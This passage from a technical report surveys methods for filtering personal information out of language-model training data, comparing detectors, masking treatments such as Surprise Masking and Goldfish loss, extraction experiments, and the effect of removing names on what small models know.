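Tuning the threshold tripled coverage, but more than half of what the filter then masked was ordinary text. The F1 score still rose clearly because it gives equal weight to precision and coverage. A developer might not consider this an improvement, since masking 15% of the ordinary text in a training set would be a large loss. That percentage could be quite different on typical web pages, because PIIBench texts contain an unusual amount of personal information.

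Most of the gap between 98.0% coverage on one benchmark and 20.5% on another probably comes from different definitions of personal information. PIIBench includes employers, places and vehicles, and Privacy Filter is designed to ignore much of this. The DeBERTa filter had probably learned PIIBench's definitions from the benchmark's training texts. Its score shows that a detector can learn a given definition from enough examples, but it may not do as well elsewhere.

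Privacy Filter adapts in the same way. On SPY, a collection of legal and medical texts, OpenAI raised its F1 from 0.545 to 0.962 by fine-tuning it on a tenth of the training examples. In *GLiNER2-PII*, Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026) tested the unadapted model on SPY with stricter scoring and found precision of about 26% and coverage of about 65%. They work for a company that makes a competing detector, but OpenAI's own figures for the unadapted model also show many false alarms. Some of these false alarms occur because SPY counts only details about the person asking the question.

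Speed is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Tyagi and colleagues estimate that running Privacy Filter costs $0.16 per million tokens. At that rate, filtering 10 trillion tokens would cost about $1.6 million. A leading developer could easily afford that, but a university group probably could not.

### What happens to a detected detail

Once a detector finds a detail, the developer has to decide what to do with it. Suppose the newspaper wrote, "Dorota Pell, 41, of Nether Sallow, said the water rose within an hour", and the detector found her name.

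| Treatment | What the model trains on | What it can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of the page | Nothing | Nothing about Dorota from this page, or about the flood |
| Placeholder | "[name], 41, of Nether Sallow, said ..." | That a 41-year-old from the village described the flood |
| Pseudonym | "Clara Voss, 41, of Nether Sallow, said ..." | The same, with a false name attached |
| Loss masking of the name | The original sentence, without learning to predict "Dorota Pell" | Possibly that Dorota Pell is 41 and lives in Nether Sallow |

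Deletion is the most thorough treatment but discards the most text. Placeholders keep the rest of the page but fill the training data with artificial markers. Pseudonyms read more naturally, but a made-up detail may belong to a real person. To avoid this, GlotCC replaced IP addresses with six that did not respond when the corpus was built. If a developer gave Dorota the same pseudonym on every page, her life story would also stay linked under the new name, and anyone who recognised it could identify her.

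With loss masking, the masked name stays visible to the model while it learns to predict the words that follow. Training can therefore still teach it to produce "Nether Sallow" after "Dorota Pell", which is what someone looking for her would want. To prevent this, the developer would have to mask the facts as well or hide the name from the model. Tyagi and colleagues caution that a model may still learn masked information through context or repetition.

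Apertus's developers also used a form of loss masking that ignores content, including whether the text is personal information. Their version of a method called Goldfish loss skipped about 2% of all training tokens, which makes it harder for the model to learn long passages word for word.

### What developers say they do

Open projects publish their filtering rules in detail, and most of those rules are narrow.

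| Project | What the filter looks for | What happens to a match |
|---|---|---|
| *Dolma* (2024), a text corpus of three trillion tokens | Email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses | A placeholder replaces it, or the page is deleted if it has six or more |
| *GlotCC* | Email addresses, public IP addresses | A dummy address replaces it |
| Hernández-Cano and colleagues | Email addresses, IP addresses, international bank account numbers | A placeholder replaces it |
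| OpenAI | A wide range, including names | A mask covers it |

Dolma's rule of six assumes that a page with many phone numbers and email addresses probably exposes other personal details too. It would delete a staff directory but keep a page about one employee. The rule affected few of Dolma's web pages, since 0.02% had one to five matches and 0.001% had six or more, or 200,000 and 10,000 pages per billion. According to Subramani and colleagues, Dolma used the detectors from *What's In My Big Data?*, so many of the strings it replaced as phone numbers may have been something else.

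False alarms have also led developers to filter less. GlotCC leaves phone numbers in place, and the Apertus team exempted mathematics and code, although code files often include their authors' email addresses. Text patterns also do not cover pictures or recordings, which supplied about 40% of the data in the continued pretraining of the smaller *Apertus 1.5* (2026) model.

OpenAI describes a more ambitious filter but does not reveal how much text it removes or how often it errs. The company says it uses a fine-tuned version of Privacy Filter in its own work, so scores for the public version may not apply to that one. Other developers disclose even less. Dolma and Apertus had both explicitly described anonymization as part of a training pipeline, but *From Data to Device* (2026), a paper about a small German model, states that, to its developers' knowledge, nobody had done so before them.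 The mistake is understandable because so few technical reports cover the subject.

### Details and life stories

All of these filters look for strings, such as a name or a phone number, but a profile consists mostly of facts in ordinary prose. The filters for Dolma, GlotCC and Apertus would leave the story about the flood unchanged. Privacy Filter might mask Dorota's name and perhaps her village, but it has no category for a job, a divorce or a pattern of weekend shifts. OpenAI designed it to prioritize identifiers and often keep context that is not strongly linked to a person.

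To measure how much this context can reveal, Tyagi and colleagues applied Privacy Filter to 200 biographical transcripts from RAT-Bench, a test in which an attacker tries to identify the person described. The attacker still identified the person in 52% of them. When GPT-5.5, a much larger model, rewrote each transcript in full, that rate fell to between 5% and 7%, but the rewriting changed more of the wording and cost $25 to $31 per million tokens. At that price, rewriting 10 trillion tokens would cost roughly $250 million to $310 million.

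Another reason to leave biographical prose in is that people appear almost everywhere in written text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) took samples of about 103,000 English web pages each and found an average of 128,000 mentions of people per sample, counting only people with a Wikidata entry. A filter that removed every page linking a person to events would take out most history and news, and much science writing, which credits discoveries to the people who made them. Masking only the names would keep more of the text, but it would remove the link between Curie and radium along with the link between a private individual and her village.

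### Public figures and private people

Developers therefore want to keep biographies of public figures and remove those of private people. Some decide what to remove according to who the person is. *KLUE* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2021), a set of Korean language tests and models, did not count a public figure's name as personal information. This rule is simple, but it would not protect a judge's home address or people who become briefly famous against their will. It is also unclear whether a local councillor, a crime victim or a woman quoted once about a flood counts as a public figure.

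For such people, it works better to decide fact by fact what to remove. OpenAI has an internal version of Privacy Filter that labels public and private details of the same type separately, so it can treat an official state residence differently from a private home. A filter like this could keep a judge's rulings in the training data and remove her address. But it is hard for a detector to judge from a short stretch of text whether a fact is public, and people often disagree about this too.

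*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people to redact documents that the researchers had already labelled. Participants agreed with 89.4% of the labels for details that should always be removed and 94.1% of those for text that should stay. Agreement fell to 47.7% for details whose sensitivity depended on context, such as a phone number that could come from a public directory or a medical record. Because people disagree about such details, no detector can match everyone's judgment, and a developer has to choose a standard knowing that many readers would have chosen differently.

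A developer could avoid some of these judgements by keeping names that appear in a reference work and masking the rest. Stranisci and Hardmeier compiled a suitable list of 10.8 million people from Wikidata. People who share a name would cause errors. The researchers also note that their sources contain more men than women, and more Westerners than people of what they call post-colonial origin. Among people whose names should be kept, a filter based on such a list would therefore mask a larger share of women and non-Westerners.

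### Who disappears from filtered text

Stranisci and Hardmeier found that filters can change who appears in training data without anyone intending it. They surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and then tested seven filters on web pages. These were filters for harmful or low-quality text, which developers use far more widely than filters for personal information. A popular list of banned words removed 4.2% of the sentences that mentioned Western women and 2.3% of those that mentioned Western men. For people of post-colonial origin, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men.

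Three filters based on trained classifiers removed less than 1% of mentions in every group, but two of them removed at least twice as large a share for women as for men. This was partly because the filters targeted sexual content. Among Western women, the occupation they removed most often was pornographic actor. Filters for text quality removed far more mentions, and a larger share for men than for women. The harshest removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women.

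None of these filters looked for personal information, and the study only counted people notable enough for Wikidata, so the percentages do not apply to Privacy Filter or Dolma's patterns. A filter for personal information could also remove too little. If it misses uncommon names more often, as OpenAI warns, people with those names would be more exposed than others. Developers could check for both problems by reporting coverage and false alarms separately for names from different groups.

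## Does removing personal details stop a model from reproducing them?

A filter can almost entirely stop a model from reproducing personal details, but only if it catches nearly every copy. The clearest evidence comes from Tyagi and colleagues, who tested OpenAI's Surprise Masking filter in both pretraining and fine-tuning. In their pretraining test, extraction of private values fell from 97% to 2%. However, those values were artificial and appeared in computer code. Other experiments also suggest that removing some people's details can expose other people's.

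### How Surprise Masking works

Most filters look for particular kinds of detail, such as phone numbers. Surprise Masking looks for text that a second language model, the reference model, predicts poorly. A password or account number is close to random, so a model that was not trained on it will give it a very low probability. The reference model should therefore be one that was not trained on the private text.

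The method first divides the text into short, overlapping windows of, for example, four tokens. It then gives each window a score:

surprise = −(sum of the natural logarithms of the tokens' probabilities) ÷ number of tokens in the window

Each probability is the one the reference model assigns to the actual token, given all the text before it. The method selects every window whose surprise reaches a threshold, which the developer chooses by trying several on labelled examples. It then masks the loss on every token in those windows.

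Suppose a message includes "code is 7391." and the number consists of two tokens, "73" and "91". The reference model gives each of these a probability of 0.01, and gives "code", "is" and the full stop 0.5 each. The negative logarithms are 4.61 and 0.69, so windows of two tokens have these scores:

| Window | Surprise |
|---|---|
| "code", "is" | 0.69 |
| "is", "73" | 2.65 |
| "73", "91" | 4.61 |
| "91", "." | 2.65 |

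A threshold of 4 selects only the window that contains the whole number. A threshold of 2 selects three windows, so it would also mask "is" and the full stop. To reduce such errors, Tyagi and colleagues can mask a token only if it appears in several selected windows. If it must appear in at least two, the lower threshold also masks only the number. They can also mask every exact repeat of a masked string, which they did within each artificial person's records.

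In the simplest version of the method, the threshold also limits how unpredictable the remaining text can be. With four-token windows and a threshold of 1, any eight-token string left fully unmasked must have a probability of at least e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000, under the reference model. The reference model could therefore have produced the string within about 3,000 attempts, on average. This is reassuring for a secret password but less so for a home address that the reference model has already memorized from public pages, because Surprise Masking would tend to leave that address in the training data.

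### Extraction after masking

For the pretraining test, Tyagi and colleagues invented 100 private values: 25 each of usernames, file paths, account numbers and recovery passwords. They placed each value in 100 of 15,000 code documents. They then trained GPT-2-small, which has only 124 million parameters, from scratch. They first trained it on web text and some of the code without any masking, and then for ten passes over the code with one of the masking methods.

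The attacker received roughly the first three quarters of each value, without the surrounding code, and sampled 128 continuations from the model. An extraction succeeded if at least one continuation matched the missing part after edits to no more than 35% of its length.

Without masking, the attacker extracted 97% of the values. Surprise Masking reduced this to 18% at an intermediate threshold and 2% at the strictest one, which masked 98.3% of the private tokens. Masking the same number of tokens at random left extraction above 90%, because most copies of each value remained unmasked. OpenAI's Privacy Filter preserved the model's performance on code but did little to prevent extraction.

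The fine-tuning test used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, and each value appeared in 100 chats. The results show in more detail how extraction depends on coverage.

| Private tokens masked | All values extracted | Usernames | File paths | Account numbers | Recovery passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 9.3% | 94.7% | 86.7% | 74.7% |
| 59.2% | 32.7% | 2.7% | 46.7% | 49.3% | 32.0% |
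| 79.1% | 21.3% | 1.3% | 36.0% | 41.3% | 6.7% |
| 94.9% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% | 13.3% | 8.0% |
| 98.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% | 9.3% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Extraction fell roughly in proportion to the share of private tokens masked. Masking 59.2% of them reduced extraction by 51%, and masking 94.9% reduced it by 92%. A filter that missed about a fifth of the private tokens left about a third of the original extraction. The 100% row is a comparison in which the researchers used their own labels to mask exactly the private values, which no developer could do with real web text.

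Masking at the strictest threshold did not clearly reduce the model's coding ability. The fine-tuned model solved 66.9% of test tasks within five attempts, compared with 60.6% without masking, a difference that could be noise. Deleting every chat that contained a masked token prevented extraction about as well, but it left only 293 of 11,250 chats, and the model then solved 28% of the tasks.

Weakening the training signal was much less effective than removing it. When the researchers reduced the influence of the masked tokens to a quarter, the attacker still extracted 32% of the values, including 92% of the file paths. They ran the deletion and weakening tests only once each, but the differences are large.

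### Why Goldfish loss does less for short details

Tyagi and colleagues also tested Goldfish loss, the form of loss masking that selects tokens regardless of their content. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to stop models from reproducing long passages. During training, it leaves a share of the tokens, such as one in four, out of the loss calculation. To reproduce a passage, the model must then guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess usually leads it away from the original text.

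If training skipped different tokens each time, a model that saw a passage often enough would eventually learn all of it. Hans and colleagues therefore use a hash function, a calculation that always turns the same input into the same number. They apply it to the 13 tokens before each token and skip that token if the result is below a cut-off. Training therefore skips the same tokens in every exact copy of a passage.

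Goldfish loss, which skips some tokens when computing the training loss, works well for long passages. After 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles, a model with 7 billion parameters had memorized 84 of them under ordinary training and none under Goldfish loss. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that skipping 2% of tokens kept the similarity between a model's output and the original below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with 8 billion parameters trained without Goldfish loss scored above 0.95 on most passages after 128 exposures. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that the method also reduced exact recitation by models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters to nearly the level for unseen text.

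Personal details are much shorter. Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect of length with a model that predicts each memorized token with probability 0.999 and guesses each skipped token with probability 0.95. If training skips one token in three, the chance of reproducing n tokens perfectly is:

0.999^(2n/3) × 0.95^(n/3)

For 256 tokens, this is 1.06%, compared with 77.40% under ordinary training. For 16 tokens, it is 75.26%, compared with 98.41%. At the 2% rate that Apertus's developers used, about 72% of 16-token details would contain no skipped token, assuming each token is skipped independently.

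A phone number may also follow different text on each page, so Goldfish loss could skip different parts of it each time, and the model might learn the whole number from several pages. Hans and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness with near-duplicate passages. In Tyagi and colleagues' tests, Goldfish loss reduced extraction but substantially worsened coding performance.

### Habits that contain no personal details

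A model can also learn something identifying from text that contains no PII. Tyagi and colleagues created 4,000 working programs as if written by ten artificial users, each with a harmless coding habit. For example, one user ended every statement with an unnecessary semicolon, and another added extra parentheses. The researchers then counted how often a model trained on the programs showed each habit in at least one of five answers to a new task.

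| Filter | Habit appeared after fine-tuning | Habit appeared after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 32.4% |
| Privacy Filter | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Random masking | 8.5% | 13.7% to 15.3% |
| Surprise Masking | 1.3% | 4.4% to 7.9% |
| Perfect masking of the habits | 1.0% | 2.2% |

The Privacy Filter made almost no difference, as expected, since semicolons aren't personal details. Surprise Masking did much better at the settings in the table, but stricter settings damaged the model. One fine-tuning setting reduced the habits to 0.8% but cut the share of tasks solved from 35% to about 21%.

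Coding habits can help someone attribute a program to its author, and the phrases that marshwren often uses in her posts could similarly help someone identify her as Dorota Pell. This experiment shows that removing PII leaves style in the training data, but it did not test whether a model can use that style to name someone. The users' identities never appeared in the prompts, so the model could not learn which habit belonged to whom.

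### From code to people

These tests deliberately made the attack easier than it would be in practice. A stalker looking for Dorota's phone number would not already have three quarters of it, so the 97% greatly overstates what they could learn by asking. The pretraining test also repeated each value in 100 documents and trained on them ten times. That made 1,000 exposures, far more than a private person's details would usually get.

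The method's success in code may not carry over to prose about people. Tyagi and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen private item had a higher surprise score than an ordinary one, where 0.5 is chance. They found 0.88 for the private values in code but only 0.66 for PIIBench's mixed personal information and 0.57 for the biographical transcripts in RAT-Bench. Unlike a random password, "physiotherapist", "divorced" and "works weekends" are ordinary words, even when together they identify someone.

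Tyagi and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that masking prevents extraction, and they have not tested whether their results hold for larger pretrained models or more varied text.

### When one person's data affects another's

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found that adding or removing one person's details can affect whether a model reproduces another's. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on Wikipedia passages into which they had inserted email addresses from the Enron corpus, each appearing once in the dataset. They then gave the model 25,000 ten-token prompts from random web pages and searched its output for the inserted addresses. This method, called cue-free extraction, cannot target a chosen person.

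Some addresses leaked only after the model had trained further on other people's addresses. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorization they observed. They also saw it in two newer open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B.

The cause was mostly overlap between names. An address such as john.mccarthy@gmail.com might start to leak after the model trains on text about other people named John or McCarthy. To test this, the researchers took 177 addresses that had started leaking late in training, removed text with matching names from the later training data, and repeated that stage of training. All but 10 of the addresses stopped leaking.

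Adding other people's addresses had a similar effect. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models from the same starting point, using 10% of the addresses for the first and adding a further 10% for each later model. When they sampled varied outputs, they extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half of the addresses and 283 from the model trained on all of them. Addresses already in the smaller datasets also became easier to extract in 41 of 45 comparisons. Of the original 10%, they extracted up to about 7.5 times as many after adding other addresses.

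Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, found the same kind of effect with artificial codes. They fine-tuned a model that reads images and text, then ranked each correct code among 20,000 candidates by the probability the model gave it. Codes that had appeared once had a median rank of about 1,160. When the researchers added other codes that appeared 8 or 16 times, the median rank of the original, unchanged codes improved to about 160. These results suggest that filtering could also protect people whose details it misses, because fewer details from other people would remain.

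Removal did not protect everyone, though. Borkar and colleagues removed all the addresses they had extracted from a model, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data, and repeated the same prompts. The new model produced addresses that the previous one had not. The prompts produced no more addresses after four rounds of removal and retraining. Removing a random 10% of addresses also exposed new ones.

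Retraining can change a model's output by chance, so Borkar and colleagues trained five more models on the unchanged data. The models trained after removals revealed more new addresses than these five did in every comparison. The newly exposed addresses had also been relatively easy for the original model to predict. The researchers think these addresses were close to being extractable from the start and emerged once the most strongly memorized ones were removed.

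The two findings are compatible. Removing details can reduce the total number that leak while exposing a few people whose details did not leak before. The experiment that needed four rounds also collected only the model's most probable output for each prompt, so removing one address could make another the most probable. Sampling many outputs might have revealed some of the later addresses earlier.

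It is less clear whether pretraining would produce the same effects. Borkar and colleagues inserted addresses throughout a small dataset, whereas web text contains far fewer addresses per page. They argue that fine-tuning could make a model reveal PII from its pretraining data, but they tested only addresses they had added during fine-tuning.

*Hubble* inserted biographies, book passages and test questions into the pretraining data of models with 1 billion parameters, and found that each kind of text barely affected how well the models memorized the others. But it did not test whether including one person's biography affected how well the models memorized another's, which is the effect that matters here.

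### Copies that a filter misses

Even an accurate filter will probably miss at least one copy of a detail that appears many times. If each copy has the same independent chance of detection, then:

chance that at least one copy remains = 1 − coverage^(number of copies)

If a filter has a 95% chance of removing each of 50 copies of a personal detail, the chance that at least one copy remains is 92%, and an average of 2.5 copies remain. In pretraining, these few copies may not matter much. Mireshghallah and Li argue that there is little risk of a model exactly repeating text it has seen fewer than four times, and models trained on the Pile rarely revealed Enron addresses that occurred only a few times. According to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), memorization rises faster than the number of copies, so reducing 50 copies to two or three could help a lot.

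How many copies of a biography must be in the training data before a model can reproduce its details depends on what the attacker already knows. *Hubble* tested an 8-billion-parameter model pretrained on 100 billion tokens that included artificial biographies. When an attacker knew most of the facts in a biography, 16 copies were enough for the model to supply a missing fact with close to 100% accuracy. Accuracy was much lower when the attacker knew only the name. For the same number of copies, it was also lower when the training data was increased to 500 billion tokens.

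In a further *Hubble* experiment, models trained on differently worded versions of the biographies still revealed the facts. With many copies, the 8-billion-parameter model answered questions that gave only a person's name more accurately after training on paraphrases than after training on exact duplicates. A filter that removes Dorota's details from the newspaper's story but misses them in several rewritten versions could therefore leave enough for a model to learn them.

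How easily a text can be extracted also depends on when it appears in training. In *Hubble*'s 1-billion-parameter models, texts inserted only during the first quarter of pretraining had become harder to extract by the end, while texts inserted only during the last quarter were easier to extract than those spread throughout. Personal details that a filter misses may therefore be more dangerous late in pretraining or during fine-tuning.

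Partly filtering a page can make a model more likely to memorize the details that remain. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to write answers that included a customer's four-digit code. When the code was visible in the customer's message, the model learned to copy it, and after 64 appearances it could recall the code without the message at a rate only close to chance. When the researchers redacted the code in the message but left it in the answer, the model had to memorize it. After 16 appearances, the model ranked the median code first among all 10,000 possibilities.

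The same could happen if a filter replaced a phone number at the top of a page with a placeholder but missed it at the bottom. Loss masking might avoid this, because the first number would remain visible for the model to copy. Nobody has yet shown how often this happens in pretraining, but the risk is a reason to check that a filter treats every occurrence on a page the same way.

The calculation of surviving copies also assumes that a filter's misses are independent, which is often untrue. A detector that doesn't recognise an uncommon surname or an unusual address format may miss it on every page where it appears. All 50 copies would then remain in the training data, and a filter with 95% average coverage would not directly protect that person.

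## What does a model lose when names are taken out of its training text?

When names are removed from the training text, the small models that researchers have tested lose most of the facts attached to those names and little else. In the closest controlled experiment so far, a model's score on factual questions fell from 33.8% to 3.7%, while its reading and common-sense scores rose. Neither result isolates the effect of removing people's names from the training text, because the researchers also removed the names of places, companies and products, and masked names in the test questions.

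### Pretraining on numbered placeholders

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) wanted models to answer from the documents they are given, not from memorized information that may be wrong or out of date. Their aim was reliability, not privacy, but their method resembles a very aggressive version of the placeholder filters some developers use.

They ran a name recogniser over the training text and replaced each name it found with a type and a number. The newspaper's sentence about the flood would become something like "Person 12, 41, of Place 7, said the water rose within an hour". A name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document, so the model can still follow who did what. Each document is numbered separately, so Person 12 in one story is unrelated to Person 12 in another.

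The method masks eleven types of name, including people, nationalities, places, organisations, products, events and book titles. It does not mask dates, ages, amounts or pronouns. The recogniser caught about 87% of the names, an estimate based on a hand check of 50 documents.

They then trained matched pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. The two models in each pair had the same design and amount of data, but one trained on the original text and the other on the masked text. Most pairs trained on 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news, and a 1.7-billion-parameter pair also trained on 10 billion and 20 billion tokens of more varied text. Because this is very little pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned every model on practice questions for each test. The models trained without names received masked questions and documents throughout, and a program turned the placeholders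 in their answers back into names.

These are the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter pair after 20 billion tokens:

| Test | Standard model | Trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a factual statement (LAMA), closed-book | 33.8% | 3.7% |
| Answering questions (SQuAD), closed-book | 27.5% | 1.9% |
| LAMA, with a relevant text | 38.9% | 45.6% |
| SQuAD, with a relevant text | 49.8% | 56.7% |
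| Checking claims against evidence (FEVER) | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 43.1% | 48.3% |
| Yes-or-no reasoning (StrategyQA) | 66.7% | 71.6% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 75.0% | 80.7% |

The FEVER figures are F1 scores on a scale of 100. The pattern was the same at every model size. In the 3-billion-parameter pair, for example, the standard model scored 40.3% on closed-book LAMA and the model trained without names scored 3.8%. On SuperGLUE, a broader set of language tests, a 1-billion-parameter model trained without names averaged 65.8, compared with 64.4 for the standard model. It trailed the standard model most, by 2.4 points, on a test of distinguishing between a word's meanings.

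Cohen and colleagues also gave a Wikipedia search tool to the 1.7-billion-parameter pair, using the versions trained on 10 billion tokens. On a set of general questions, the model trained without names searched 56% of the time and got 44.9% right, while the standard model searched 41% of the time and got 38.2% right. The standard model also gave more answers that the evidence did not support (21.5% against 13.2%). Removing names from the training text does not appear to have made the model worse at looking things up, so a filter may not hinder search-based profiling.

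### How much had the model really forgotten?

Masking the test questions makes the closed-book scores hard to interpret. A question about where Barack Obama was born becomes one about where Person 74 was born. Even a model that had memorized Obama's biography could not answer it, so masking the questions accounts for some of the drop from 33.8% to 3.7%.

The obvious check is to ask the same model closed-book questions with the real names left in. Cohen and colleagues tested a model on natural names, but they describe the test as open-book, meaning the model has the relevant documents. Their summary still lists a closed-book score of 2.9% for this model, the same as with masked names. That could be a real measurement or a figure carried over from the masked-name test. Some other scores in this check also don't match the main results. The model scores 69.2% on CommonsenseQA, but no model in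 the main results scored above 48.3%.

Another comparison gives better evidence of real forgetting. The researchers took a standard model that averaged 34.1% on the two closed-book tests and continued its pretraining on masked text. Its average fell only to 28.5%, while a model trained on masked text from the start averaged 2.9%. A model could hardly get 28.5% of fully masked questions right, so this test probably left at least some real names in place. If both models faced the same questions, most of the gap between their scores must come from what they had learned, and masking names late in pretraining would remove few of the facts a model already holds.

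The researchers also varied how many of the detected names they masked. Since the recogniser finds only about 87% of names, the true shares are lower than the nominal ones:

| Detected names masked | Approximate share of all names | Closed-book average | Fall from the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 34.1% | – |
| Half | 44% | 20.9% | 39% |
| Three quarters | 65% | 9.0% | 74% |
| All | 87% | 2.9% | 91% |

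Recall therefore fell roughly in line with coverage, much as extraction did in Tyagi and colleagues' tests of Surprise Masking. Masking the same proportion of tokens at random, whether or not they were names, left the average at 28.7%.

Removing names should also cause real forgetting, because a model that never sees "Marie Curie" near "radium" cannot learn that she discovered it. The model can still learn about people whose names the recogniser missed. Cohen and colleagues argue that the missed names matter little, since they tend to be rare and account for a small part of what a model knows. For privacy, rare names matter more, because they mostly belong to private people such as Dorota Pell. LAMA and SQuAD would not reveal this problem, because their questions cover things well known enough to appear in reference works.

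Masked text can also identify someone by description, as in Cohen and colleagues' example of a sentence about the 44th president of the world's most powerful country. They trained simple classifiers to identify the person or thing a text was about from a model's internal state. The classifiers were right 78.4% of the time for the standard model and 52.1% of the time for the one trained without names. The 52.1% figure is hard to judge because they do not report how many candidates the classifiers had to choose between, but it suggests that context often reveals an identity. Removing names may therefore protect much less against attribute inference than against recall.

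### Why did the other scores rise?

Cohen and colleagues think that a model with few stored facts learns to attend more closely to the text it is given. In one of their examples, the supplied evidence neither supported nor contradicted the claim that Taylor Swift wrote a song about artificial intelligence. The standard model labeled the claim false. The model trained with names masked was given "Person 467" in place of her name and correctly answered that it did not have enough information. Masking names raised the average reading score from 43.1 to 48.1, while masking random tokens raised it only to 44.0, so the gain was not just an effect of adding noise to the training text.

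However, the placeholders probably made the tests easier. In a masked passage, a single token replaces even a long name, and the model can often find the answer by choosing among the few placeholders. The standard model had to write out the full name. When the researchers restored the real names, one model's FEVER score dropped from 93.8 to 89.6. The best standard model in the main results scored 87.5, so the format explains only part of the advantage on this test.

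The standard model that continued its training on masked text got much better at reading such text while keeping most of its closed-book recall. Its average reading score rose from 43.1 to 46.8, about three quarters of the gain from masking names throughout training, though the extra training may account for some of the rise.

The common-sense results are stranger, because few of those questions depend on names. One StrategyQA question asks whether a microwave would heat a brick faster than a glass of water. The recogniser mislabelled "microwave" as a product name, so the model trained without names was asked about "Product 195" instead. It correctly answered no, while the standard model answered yes. Unless the accompanying text explained what Product 195 was, the correct answer was a guess. It is safer to conclude that masking names did not measurably harm common sense than that it improved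 it.

A model can become better at using evidence without forgetting facts. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) inserted search queries and their results into ordinary training documents. They did not train their models to predict the search results, but they left every fact in the original documents for the models to learn. On every knowledge-heavy test, a 1.4-billion-parameter model with search matched or beat a conventionally trained 3.3-billion-parameter model that had used a similar amount of computing power. After fine-tuning, the search-trained models also followed supplied evidence more readily when it contradicted well-known facts. Developers can therefore train a model to rely on documents without removing names from its training text.

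### From small models to large ones

Nobody has yet trained a matched pair of models that differ only in whether people's names were in the training text. Cohen and colleagues also removed other names, such as Paris, Toyota and the Second World War, and LAMA tests facts about many subjects besides people. A filter that masked only people's names would leave many of those facts in place, so the fall from 33.8% to 3.7% overstates how much factual knowledge a model would lose. The near absence of other losses is more reassuring. Removing eleven types of name didn't make a small model worse at reading or common sense, so removing only people's names probably wouldn't either.

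This is much less certain for large models. According to OpenAI's public summary, GPT-6 Astra trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, over 500 times as many as the largest run here. The standard 1.7-billion-parameter model got only 66.7% on StrategyQA, where random guessing would get about 50%. Models this weak cannot show whether masking names would harm more demanding work, such as following a historian's argument or comparing two judges' rulings, where it may help to know who the people are. Cohen and colleagues say the effects could differ at trillions of tokens. They also expect a standard model to do better when no good documents are available.

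### Moving facts into a database

Users want a model to answer questions about Marie Curie even if its weights hold few facts about her. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried to do this by moving facts about named people and things into a separate database during pretraining. Researchers later called these systems Limited Memory Language Models.

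The researchers had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents, then used those annotations to train a smaller model to do the same for their whole training set, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The smaller model stored each fact in a database as an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Marie Curie, birthplace, Warsaw", and inserted a lookup into the text before each fact. The database had 54.6 million entries.

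During pretraining, the language model might read "Marie Curie was born in", followed by a lookup of her birthplace and the returned value, "Warsaw". Training teaches it to write the lookup but not to predict the returned value. The model learns when to look up a fact and how to use the result, with less pressure to memorize the fact itself. When it later writes its own lookup, a program finds the closest match in the database and pastes the value into the text.

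This method applies loss masking to the fact instead of the name. The model could learn Dorota Pell's name from the news story, but the method would make it less likely to memorize her village.

*CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a more flexible successor. When the model needs a fact, the program takes the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, instead of a query written in words, and searches for the database entry whose own list is most similar. The entries are short pieces of text, so they can hold facts that don't fit the entity-relation-value format. Wikipedia alone yielded about 240 million entries, and adding a large collection of web text brought the total to 2.2 billion.

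Both designs made small models much more accurate when the database was available. The table shows a 382-million-parameter model from the first study and a 360-million-parameter model from the second, each beside a standard model trained on the same Wikipedia text. In the first test, the models fill in the missing word in a factual statement. The second test measures the accuracy of the claims in biographies the models write.

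| Study | Model | Missing word (T-REx) | Biographies (FactScore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Standard | 52.0% | 14.0% |
| | With database | 58.1% | 31.9% |
| | Database switched off | 38.5% | 12.8% |
| Feldman and colleagues | Standard | 46.3% | 10.0% |
| | With database | 47.4% | 34.2% |
| | Database switched off | 27.4% | 18.7% |

Neither group found a meaningful loss in general language understanding. A version of Feldman and colleagues' model that was trained on web text answered 21.7% of a set of deliberately difficult factual questions, about the same as GPT-4o mini, compared with 1.3% for its standard counterpart.

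With the database switched off, the models still completed well over half as many statements as the standard models did. Some of these answers are probably guesses. In one T-REx item, the model has to fill in the missing word in a sentence saying that Jaideep Sahni, born in 1968, is an Indian something, and it could guess "actor" without knowing anything about him. The test also counts an answer as correct if the right word is among the first five the model produces. Even so, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some facts remain in the weights.

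The biography scores are weak evidence about forgetting, because standard models of this size recall few biographical facts to begin with. In Feldman and colleagues' study, the model did better than the standard one even without its database, perhaps because it generated safer claims. The models trained on web text allow a clearer comparison. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the standard model scored 18.6% and the model with its database switched off scored 9.2%, so the design removed about half of the recall that this test can measure.

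### Deleting a fact from the database

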